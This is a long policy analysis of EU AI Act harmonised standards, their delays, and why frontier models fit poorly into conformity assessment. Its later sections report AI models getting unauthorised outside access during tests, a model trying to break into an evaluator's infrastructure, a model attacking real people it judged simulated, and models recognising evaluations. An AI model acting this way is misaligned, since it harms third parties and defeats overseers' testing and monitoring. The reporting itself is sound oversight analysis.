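JTC 21 began its high-risk standards under request M/593, which the Commission sent to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman. The request covers ten areas. According to The European Files, three concern the provider's procedures (risk management, quality management and conformity assessment) and seven concern the system itself (data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. They approved the first, on quality management, in July 2026.

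### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The committee started work before the AI Act was adopted. The Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024, thirteen months after the request, so the drafters spent their first year working from the Commission's 2021 proposal and whatever they could learn about the negotiations. Even the definition of an AI system changed in that time.

After CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, the Commission revised the request that June, under the number M/613, and gave them until August. Two months or so was unlikely to be enough, because the drafts still had to go through a public enquiry. They missed the August deadline too, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Neither the original request nor the revised one covers general-purpose models.

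The missed deadlines allowed the Commission to bypass the committee by writing common specifications under Article 41, but it kept pressing the committee instead. At a plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards, according to the trade unions' delegation in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

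### Accuracy and robustness without a number

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure for either. Product law is often this vague. The EU's directive on lifts requires the ropes to provide an "adequate" level of safety, and the European lift standard turns this into a calculation. A lift that hangs from three or more ropes needs a safety factor of at least twelve, meaning the ropes could hold at least twelve times the load they will carry. Engineers could agree on that figure because they all measure rope strength the same way and have seen many ropes wear out.

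Bisconti and Galisai attribute much of the difficulty with AI to the lack of such a basis. The same system can give different outputs on different runs, its performance depends on the data it is given, and methods for evaluating it are immature. Testing a CV-screening tool on one employer's applicants may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform for another employer.

Even with a reliable test, the committee would have to choose what to count. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A tool that rejects everyone is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 90 percent. A more useful tool accepts 80 of the suitable applicants and 150 of the others. It is right 830 times, so its accuracy is only 83 percent. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure here, and a standard can at least require the provider to report separately how often the tool rejects suitable applicants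 and how often it accepts unsuitable ones.

The provider could also lower the tool's cut-off score. Suppose the tool then finds 95 of the 100 suitable applicants but lets through 300 unsuitable ones. The employer has to read 395 applications instead of 230 to reach 15 more suitable people. No one can determine statistically whether those 15 people are worth the extra work. When a camera system in a railway station looks for people on a wanted list, a lower cut-off means that the police stop more innocent passengers, and a sensible person might set it quite differently. One figure for all high-risk systems would therefore be wrong for most of them.

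Robustness is harder still, because Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and a provider can nearly always do a little more. Suppose the CV tool finds 80 of 100 suitable applicants when they submit clean files, but only 68 when they submit scanned paper. The committee would have to decide whether the test should include scans, spelling mistakes and foreign degree titles, and how large a drop to tolerate. If older applicants send most of the scans, the drop could also amount to discrimination. Training a model to cope with distorted inputs can make it somewhat worse on ordinary ones, so a strict rule on robustness may reduce the accuracy that the same article requires.

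Adequate cybersecurity, which Article 15 also requires, is easier to define for some products. The AI Act treats a high-risk system as secure enough if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's essential requirements. No other EU law defines adequate accuracy for a hiring tool in this way.

The committee can avoid choosing a number by writing a procedural rule. Article 9 already requires providers to test against measures and thresholds they have defined beforehand. A standard could also require them to justify the threshold, report how many cases they tested and break down the results by group. This would help authorities spot a weak justification or a test on only thirty CVs. But it leaves the value judgement to the company that wants to sell the product. If that company picks a generous threshold and documents it properly, the presumption of conformity could protect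 its choice.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reached a similar conclusion after interviewing experts who were developing the standards. It found that lawmakers expected the standards to clarify the Act's essential requirements, but that neither the law nor the standards were likely to answer the legal and political questions those requirements raise. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw propose a remedy: the Commission should take charge and issue common specifications when a digital standard attracts serious political disagreement.

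Their proposal would give the decision to the Commission, which, unlike JTC 21, answers to the European Parliament. The decision would not be much easier, because the Commission would need many of the same engineers and would find no better evidence about the right cut-off for a CV tool. But a body with a public mandate would make the choice and have to defend it.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

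By autumn 2025, the high-risk duties were due to apply in less than a year and the committee had not finished any of the standards. At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aimed at making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two departures from the usual procedure.

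The boards told JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Normally the working groups write the text themselves.

The October decision also allows a draft that passes the public enquiry to go straight to publication, without the usual revision and formal vote. JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

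Several committee members objected, warning that a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps would weaken the "core principle of consensus" and could have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates over working methods and rules on participation among the hundreds of experts involved. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, saw a conflict between meeting the Act's deadline and getting the standards technically right.

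CEN and CENELEC had a reasonable answer to part of this. They had consulted organisations representing workers, consumers and small firms, the enquiry remained open to everyone, and, as CMS notes, they relied on existing rules to shorten the procedure. Waiting until 2029 for a perfect text would serve providers poorly, because they would have to obey the law without any standard until then.

The objection is stronger because the fast-tracked drafts, according to CMS, dealt with trustworthiness, data sets and bias. These are the areas in which the committee has to make most of its value judgements. Suppose a consumer group finds during the enquiry that a draft lets providers choose too lenient a test for bias. If enough national bodies approve the draft anyway, it is published with that weakness, and companies can use it until the next version appears. The Commission could still refuse to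 cite the standard in the Official Journal, but that check protects the public better against a standard that conflicts with the law than against one that is lawful but weak.

The measures have also saved less time than the boards hoped. A year after the decision, all the requested standards except the one on quality management were still under development, according to the timeline the European Parliamentary Research Service updated on 21 October 2026.

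### EN 18286, the first standard to finish

The exception is EN 18286:2026, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was close to its public enquiry when the boards met in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October, and announced the citation five days later. The citation came almost three years and five months after the first request.

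According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard contains requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any organisation that provides AI systems, whatever its sector. It follows Article 17 of the Act, which requires the firm with the CV-screening tool to have, among other things, a written plan for complying with the Act. The plan must cover how the firm will carry out the conformity assessment and handle later changes to the tool, such as retraining it on new applicants.

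The firm also needs procedures for design, testing and data, and it must apply them to this tool. After the sale, it must collect evidence from employers about how the tool performs. It also needs a routine for reporting serious incidents to the authority, in most cases within fifteen days of learning about them. A serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by the tool may qualify. Managers must decide who is responsible for each task.

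Many companies already hold ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and may wonder why they need another standard. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. In a July 2026 webinar, the British standards body BSI (2026) compared six of the duties in Article 17 with what ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 offer.

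| Duty under Article 17 | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | None | None |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | General rules for making products | Requirements for the process, with optional controls |
| Data management | None | Optional controls |
| Monitoring after sale | None | Evaluation of the organisation's own performance |
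| Reporting serious incidents | None | None |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | None | None |

BSI's comparison slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 covers, since the standard includes an optional control on telling users about incidents. A company could build on that control, but the Act requires a report to an authority by a deadline. The gaps mostly concern dealings with regulators, which is unsurprising because neither ISO standard was written for a particular law. Quality also has a different meaning in the ISO 9001 tradition, where it depends largely on what customers require, so a hiring tool that rejects too many older applicants might still satisfy the employer using it.

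EN 18286 is the first official benchmark the CV firm can use to check its own management system, but it sets no accuracy target and includes no test for bias. Article 17 also requires a provider to list the technical standards it applies and, where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement, to explain how it will comply by other means. For now, a company that follows EN 18286 carefully will still have to write many of these explanations.

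It is also unclear whether EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity at all. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, which contains Articles 8 to 15, and the European Commission's text for the revised standardisation request mentions Articles 9 to 15. But the standard covers Article 17, which is in Section 3. Smith wrote, while EN 18286 was still a draft, that it would "hopefully" give a presumption for Article 17.

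A 2026 amendment to Article 40 makes this reading more plausible because it provides for future standards that support a presumption under both sections, but it leaves the older sentence unchanged. In practice, an authority would find it awkward to punish a firm for following a standard that the Commission had requested, checked and cited. A court might still have to decide who carries the burden of proof.

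### How long companies need

Companies need time to comply with a new standard. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) studies this problem through in-depth interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications in different sectors, including Mistral, which makes general-purpose models, and the defence company Helsing. It describes the state of the draft standards and examines how companies, especially start-ups and other small firms, were coping with the prospect of them.

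Kilian and colleagues' main finding was that the timetable for applying the standards was unrealistic for most organisations, and smaller ones in particular. An organisation needs six to twelve months to put one technical standard into practice, according to the summary in the OECD's *Making digital regulation work*. When the study came out in March 2025, most of the standards were due at the end of that year or early in 2026, and the high-risk duties were to apply in August 2026. A firm with one or two people to apply several standards at once could hardly have met that deadline.

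The study gives a good picture of what these companies expected, but its figure is an estimate, since nobody had yet implemented a finished standard. The interviewees also stood to gain from a delay. The German AI Association, an industry group, produced the study with the General Catalyst Institute, and the venture capital firm behind that institute has invested in both Mistral and Helsing. The estimate is still plausible, because companies commonly take that long to prepare for an ISO certificate, but 23 interviews of this kind are not enough to settle how long the delay should be.

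### How the missing standards delayed the law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. One amendment tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission finding that standards or other support were available. The duties would have applied to Annex III uses six months after that finding and to AI in regulated products twelve months after it. Even without a finding, they would have applied by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

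With a movable date, no company would have had to comply before it had the means, but nobody could have planned around the date. The standards committee would in effect have controlled when the law applied, so companies that wanted more time would have had another reason to argue about every clause.

The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The final dates in the proposal became the starting dates, which delays the duties for Annex III uses by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. According to a footnote in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

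Recital 40 of the amending law attributes the delay to the late arrival of "standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and to the slow creation of national authorities. Even if JTC 21 had finished the standards on time, some countries would have had nobody to enforce the rules.

Companies have nearly fourteen months between the citation of EN 18286 and December 2027, which is enough by the estimate of six to twelve months. The other standards leave little time to spare. If the Commission cites a standard after 2 December 2026, companies will have less than a year left, and if it cites one after 2 June 2027, they will have less than six months. The legislators told the Commission to have support ready "in due time", but they did not provide for another postponement if that support is late.

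The delay will also leave more systems outside the high-risk rules after 2027. Under Article 111, these rules apply to a system already on the market at the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. If the CV firm first sells its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without a conformity assessment. The postponement extends this exemption to systems that enter the market during the additional sixteen months. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but tools for private employers have no such deadline.

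The exemption matters less if providers change their products often. Software firms tend to update constantly, and a major redesign would bring the CV tool under the Act. But the exemption gives the provider a reason to delay a redesign that might make the tool fairer.

The missing standards can mean an outside inspection by a notified body for some makers of physical products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid this if it has followed harmonised standards. When the product contains a high-risk AI system, the amended Article 43 allows this exemption only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the requirements in Section 2. EN 18286 does not meet that condition because it deals with Section 3. Unless the other standards are ready by August 2028, such a manufacturer will need a notified body for a product it could otherwise have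 assessed itself.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the older product laws together. A maker of medical devices, for example, would prefer one set of tests and documents to two. Under Recital 21, these joint standards should build on harmonised standards already cited under each law, so most of them will have to wait until JTC 21 has finished the first set.

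The Act originally let microenterprises set up their quality management system in a simplified way, and the Omnibus extends this to all small and medium-sized companies. The CV firm may therefore not need everything in EN 18286, although it must still be rigorous enough to keep its tool within the law.

### Plans to revise the framework itself

The Commission was already unhappy with the wider system when the trouble with AI standards arose. According to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, it counts long delays in standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the single market, which it calls the "Terrible Ten", and considers the NLF's product rules outdated. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

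The Commission plans to revise the NLF, the Market Surveillance Regulation and Regulation 1025/2012 together, as a "European Product Act". The European Commission (2026) told the Parliament that it expected to propose the new NLF and market surveillance rules in the third quarter of 2026. KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* puts the proposal for the standardisation law at the end of the same quarter and adds that the Commission had finished its impact assessment in May. In June 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described the whole package as forthcoming.

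It is less clear whether the Commission kept to this schedule. The law firm MAAK writes that a standardisation proposal "has followed", but this passing remark is weak evidence and gives no details of the proposal. A proposal would change nothing until the Parliament and the Council adopted it.

A new standardisation law would affect AI more directly than a new NLF. Regulation 1025/2012 governs standardisation requests to CEN and CENELEC, so a change to its rules on deadlines or participation could affect JTC 21's later work. The AI Act contains its own copies of the NLF's model clauses, so a new NLF would not change them unless the legislators amended the Act too.

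Reform will most likely give common specifications a larger role. In May 2025, the Commission proposed in a separate package, Omnibus IV, to add them as a fallback to many older product laws, much as Article 41 does in the AI Act. Experience with the AI Act suggests that having this power is not enough, because the Commission has been able to use it since the first deadline passed but has preferred to wait.

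The standards bodies and the consumer organisation ANEC would both rather reform the current system than replace it. In *European Product Act*, CEN and CENELEC support revising the three laws in parallel but want the result to be two legal acts. In *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC asks for clearer requests from the Commission and warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness. It also wants the Commission to replace the outside consultants who now assess draft standards with a permanent in-house team of specialists from several disciplines. Such a team could include a discrimination lawyer, who might notice a lenient bias test before the standard containing it is cited.

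## Where general-purpose models do not fit conformity assessment

A further request from the Commission could, in principle, extend JTC 21's work to general-purpose models. Conformity assessment is a harder problem because it relies on conditions that a lift or an insulin pump meets but a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) often does not. An insulin pump has a stated purpose and a settled design. Its maker can test it in a laboratory and expect it to work the same way in a patient's home.

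Some of the mismatches are differences of degree, which assessors could handle with better tests or more staff. Differences of kind are more serious because the procedure depends on something that does not exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough guide to telling the two apart. It classifies each unsolved problem in the stages of risk management as a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to put agreed practice into effect. A failure of practice suggests a difference of degree, and a poor fit may indicate a difference of kind, though some of the paper's labels are disputable.

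### An intended purpose

The maker of an insulin pump starts by stating what the pump is for and who will use it. From that, an engineer can work out how accurate the dose has to be and what could go wrong, such as an air bubble in the tube or a child pressing the buttons. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the usual next steps in sectors such as medical devices and machinery. The engineer grades each hazard by the severity and likelihood of the harm, and a grid that combines the two grades shows which risks the maker may accept. To reduce the others, the maker first changes the design, then adds guards, and finally gives the user safety information.

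Nobody can write that opening sentence for a model like GPT-4, the example Pouget and Zuhdi use. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word, and people then used it to write code and plan holidays. An assessor would hold the model to different requirements if it gave advice on a clinical condition than if it conducted job interviews. Pouget and Zuhdi found that without a particular scenario, discussion turned to generic risks such as hate speech or leaked personal data, which are hard to turn into checks an inspector can carry out.

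Their account of medical AI suggests that the trouble comes more from the lack of a defined purpose than from AI itself. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 medical devices that used AI carried the CE mark in Europe, more than half of them for radiology, although no standard covered AI in such devices. Regulators were comfortable with most of them because each did a narrow job and had been trained on a well-defined dataset.

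In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, Claire Boine and David Rolnick argued that general-purpose systems do not fit its structure. The Act classifies systems largely by purpose, so a system that can be used for nearly everything could belong in several classes or in none. Judging whether its accuracy is "appropriate" also requires knowing what it is meant to do. Ziosi and colleagues cite Boine and Rolnick for the practical point that people who manage these risks must look beyond intended uses.

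A safety engineer would reply that product law already requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. People stand on chairs, for example, so a chair must hold a standing person. The provider of the CV-screening tool should likewise expect some employers to use its scores for promotions. Ziosi and colleagues treat misuse as an area where organisations fail to put agreed practice into effect, and they note that most do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

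It seems too hopeful to expect an assessor to list every way a general-purpose model could be misused. Standing on a chair is foreseeable because everyone knows what a chair is for, and people can do only so many other things with one. A model's possible misuses depend on the prompt and on the tools that somebody connects to it later, so adding to the list brings the assessor only slightly closer to completing it.

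A better reply is that engineers can start from the harm. One established method is the fishbone diagram, in which analysts place an accident at the fish's head and draw its possible causes as bones leading back from it. They could begin with a deliberately started epidemic, work out what help the culprit would have needed, and test whether the model can provide it. The method works less well when causes interact, as when competing companies push each other to cut corners, but it does not require the model to have an intended purpose.

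Chemicals law uses a similar idea. The EU bars shops from selling ammonium nitrate above a certain nitrogen content to the general public because people can make bombs from it, even though most buyers want fertiliser. Regulators can therefore control a product with no fixed purpose by considering how people could misuse it, as the Code of Practice does. This differs in kind from conformity assessment in the usual sense, which judges a product against its intended purpose.

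### A finished design

A conformity assessment describes a product at one moment. Under the AI Act, a later change that was not foreseen in the assessment and that affects compliance is a "substantial modification", and the provider has to assess the product again. A lift may keep the same design for years, whereas a chatbot's developer may replace the model several times a year and adjust its filters and instructions even more often.

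Medical regulators have found a workable way to handle products that change after approval. In the United States, the maker of a device that contains AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for approval. The plan sets out which changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the Food and Drug Administration has accepted the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, a program that looks for tumours in X-rays might retrain every year on new images, as long as it still finds at least 95 of the 100 tumours in a fixed test set. Article 43 of the AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue learning after sale, under which a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented it at the first assessment.

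A frontier developer could adopt much of this, since it can number its versions and keep an exact copy of each. A change plan can cover the developer's own retraining, but it is less help with abilities that users draw out of an unchanged model in ways the developer cannot foresee. A model may succeed at a task it failed in the laboratory once someone writes a better prompt, connects a web browser or lets it work for longer. Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have.

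AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may also drift in their behaviour as they store memories and adjust to feedback. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace this drift. But a provider that keeps good logs can at least see when the agent's behaviour has moved outside what the provider assessed, and reassess it.

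Medicines are the closest parallel. Doctors discover side effects and new uses for years after approval, though the pill stays the same, so regulators collect reports after sale. A frontier model changes faster than a pill, and more people contribute to the changes, but these are differences of degree.

General-purpose models make it harder to say who is responsible. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) write that the Act assumes a value chain in which one company provides a model, another builds a system on it, and a deployer uses the system. In their view, the real market is more like a web, where developers build models on the output of other models and companies combine several models in one product. Cloud platforms that host large numbers of models could be pivotal for monitoring risks, but the Act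 barely addresses them. With agents, much of the risk depends on the deployer's choices.

Suppose the CV firm takes a freely available model from such a platform, where a third company has already adapted it for reading CVs. An employer then discovers that the tool marks down women who took parental leave. The CV firm may have to report this to the authority as a serious incident. But according to Meyers and colleagues, if the model does not pose systemic risk, the Act does not require the firm and the model's developer to share such information with each other, or the developer to monitor the model after release. Other firms that use the model may therefore repeat the mistake.

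Older standards offer some help. Pouget and Zuhdi point to IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, which requires manufacturers to assess the safety of third-party software they build into their products. If the supplier's documentation falls short, the manufacturer must analyse the risks in detail and add its own controls. This is manageable when the third-party software performs one small function. But when a firm builds on a general-purpose model, the model makes up most of the product, and Pouget and Zuhdi were unsure how far such a firm could correct bias or unreliability inherited from the model.

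Meyers and colleagues would still let the law make one company mainly responsible before sale. After sale, everyone in the chain would have a duty to share the information others need to resolve an incident. They also want general principles of cooperation instead of rigid roles. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, and loosely defined roles tend to suit large companies with good lawyers. But the gap in incident reporting is real, and the legislators could close it without abandoning the product-safety method.

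### Danger before the sale

In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, all in tests from the same outside partner. The company found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts and discovered the January one later. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

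A lift still in the factory, by contrast, endangers only the people around it, and workplace-safety law protects them. Product law therefore need only apply once the maker places the lift on the market, and its strongest powers, such as recall, deal with products that have already left the factory. The AI Act likewise excludes, in Article 2, research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Even a thorough conformity assessment of the finished Opus 4.6 would have come too late to protect the owner of the system that the early version entered.

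Other fields have long regulated dangerous work before there is anything to sell. A drug company needs permission before it gives a new drug to the first volunteer. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses must follow containment rules that depend on the virus, and a nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts a reactor. These rules apply to an experiment or a site, and often someone outside the organisation must approve the work before it begins.

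CE marking has no equivalent step, so this is a fundamental departure from existing product law, although the remedy would be familiar in nuclear engineering. The Code of Practice has signatories assess risk while they are still developing a model.

The four incidents may well have been ordinary mistakes, which a careful company can prevent with better network settings. Less reassuringly, the January incident went unnoticed until August, when Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with an outside evaluator.

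### A criterion that an inspector can measure

Ziosi and colleagues use risk thresholds from aviation and nuclear power to show what frontier AI lacks. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If a type of aircraft flies 50 million hours a year, a failure at that rate would occur about once in 20 years. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and one below one in a million broadly acceptable.

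Pouget and Zuhdi give an equally exact example from medicine. For diagnostic tests for infections such as HIV, the European Commission has specified how many experiments the maker must run, whether laypeople or experts should carry them out, what to measure and which thresholds the test must meet.

Developers of frontier models mostly use capability thresholds instead. A developer might decide, for example, that a model able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon may go on sale only with stronger safeguards. This threshold describes what the model can do, but not how many people would try to make a weapon, what else they would need or how often the safeguards would fail, so nobody can derive a probability of harm from it. Ziosi and colleagues add that such thresholds are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, including those to fundamental rights.

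The conclusions are also often expressed in words rather than numbers. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions, because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. These ratings do not show by what factor the estimated risk had grown, which an aircraft engineer would want to know.

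Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Frontier developers, however, choose different baselines, including a competitor's latest model. If each release adds 10 percent to the risk of the one before, and every developer accepts that increase, the risk more than doubles after eight releases without anyone having approved a doubling. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

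An engineer might find the comparison with aviation a little unfair, because the one-in-a-billion figure covers failures of the aircraft but not hijackings, which airport security handles separately. Much of the worry about frontier models concerns deliberate misuse. Nuclear engineers estimated the odds of accidents that had never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers can similarly break a scenario into steps and estimate the odds of each. The estimates will be poor at first, because many safeguards for frontier models are too new to have a track record.

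Regulators can set a threshold even when evidence is limited. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission could require further investigation of a hiring system if its scores consistently differed by 20 percent between protected groups. The CV tool's gap between 24 and 30 shortlisted applicants would exactly meet that threshold if the Commission applied it to shortlisting rates.

Ziosi and colleagues classify the missing criteria as a poor fit with traditional risk management. For misuse, the difference seems to be one of degree, because attempts and incidents will gradually provide a record to base estimates on. For the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions on a large scale, the first recorded incident might be the disaster itself, and estimates could remain guesswork until then.

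### Test methods that stay valid

Standards usually take about three years to develop and often more than five to update, according to Pouget and Zuhdi. This is fast enough for a test of lift ropes, because steel does not change much in that time.

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR did not find one and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. For Mythos 5.1, which it reported on in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had access to the model for ten working days and ran a few tests itself. By 23 September, it had also assessed Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step above the previous generation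 on tasks with checkable results.

An inspector can find a rope's limit by adding weight until it breaks. In June, METR in effect had no harder tasks to give the newest models. A committee that had spent three years turning METR's 38 tasks into a standard would have published a test that could no longer show what those models were unable to do.

Outsiders also struggle to repeat the developers' own tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal test set-ups, on large computing budgets or on configurations that are not publicly available, and that this is common in the industry. Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompt wording can also change the results.

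A model may also find a way to cheat on a test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a set-up error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure. If it had succeeded, its score might not have shown whether it could do the task.

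Engineers know how to write rules for technology that keeps changing. A standard can set the requirements for a good test, such as that its tasks were not in the training data, and leave the tasks themselves to a list that a technical body revises every few months. Exam boards similarly keep the syllabus and change the questions. Pouget and Zuhdi also suggested technical reports, which committees can finish sooner than standards.

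According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the Commission takes "state of the art" to mean well-established techniques rather than the latest research. This is an obstacle for general-purpose models because a technique in this field may be out of date by the time it is well established. More money and staff would ease the problem, since it is one of speed, so general-purpose models differ from other products here only in degree.

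### The same behaviour in the test and in use

Ordinary products cannot tell a test from real use, so inspectors can normally assume that a product that passes will behave the same way afterwards. In 2015, American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. The EU has since required tests on the open road as well.

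Frontier models can often recognise tests without being programmed to. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If an aware model's behaviour is invariant, its test results can still reflect how it behaves outside tests.

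UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96 percent of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, rather than what it can do.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that the institute had developed by April. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the testers look for signs that it sabotages safety research. To make its tests more convincing, UK AISI also wrote software that imitates the environment in which a company would really use the model. The institute had therefore already tried to make its tests harder to recognise when it obtained the 96 percent figure.

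The figure needs careful reading because a model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one. Suppose a model flags 96 of 100 tests and 90 of 100 real tasks as possible tests. If it meets equal numbers of both, its flags are right only about 52 percent of the time. If it still flags 96 of the tests but just 5 of the real tasks, its flags are right about 95 percent of the time, and it could easily behave well only when tested. Souly and colleagues therefore study both how inclined a model is to distinguish tests from real tasks and how well it can do so.

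A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic examined transcripts of its own behavioural tests with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. According to cheema, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a model that is only slightly more cautious in tests poses a different problem from one that hides a willingness to do harm.

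Testers also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it recognises a test. Anthropic stated in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of tests was significant and that the model did not always put this into words. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

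A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

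The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that real people would be harmed. The fact that attacking a simulated person harms nobody therefore does not seem to excuse all of its attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that nothing around it is real.

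With most products, an engineer who doubts a test can check the design instead. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that engineers can break conventional software into simple parts and check them one at a time, then in combination. They compare most machine-learning systems to the human body rather than an engine, because assessors can judge them only by intensive testing. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the main functional-safety standard, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems for much the same reason. If behaviour in the test does not carry over to use, assessors have little else to go on. This is a difference in kind from other products, and it undermines conformity assessment more than any of the other differences.

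Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings. They could then suppress the internal signals that accompany a model's suspicion that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. This would replace some guesswork with measurement, but the method would have to be very reliable before an inspector could sign a certificate based on it.

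The engineer's remaining answer is post-market monitoring. Pilots may fly more carefully when an examiner is in the cockpit, so airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights. Monitoring works well for small, frequent faults, which the maker can correct before they do much damage, but badly for rare disasters. It also works only if someone can see what the model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

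## Why general-purpose models got separate rules

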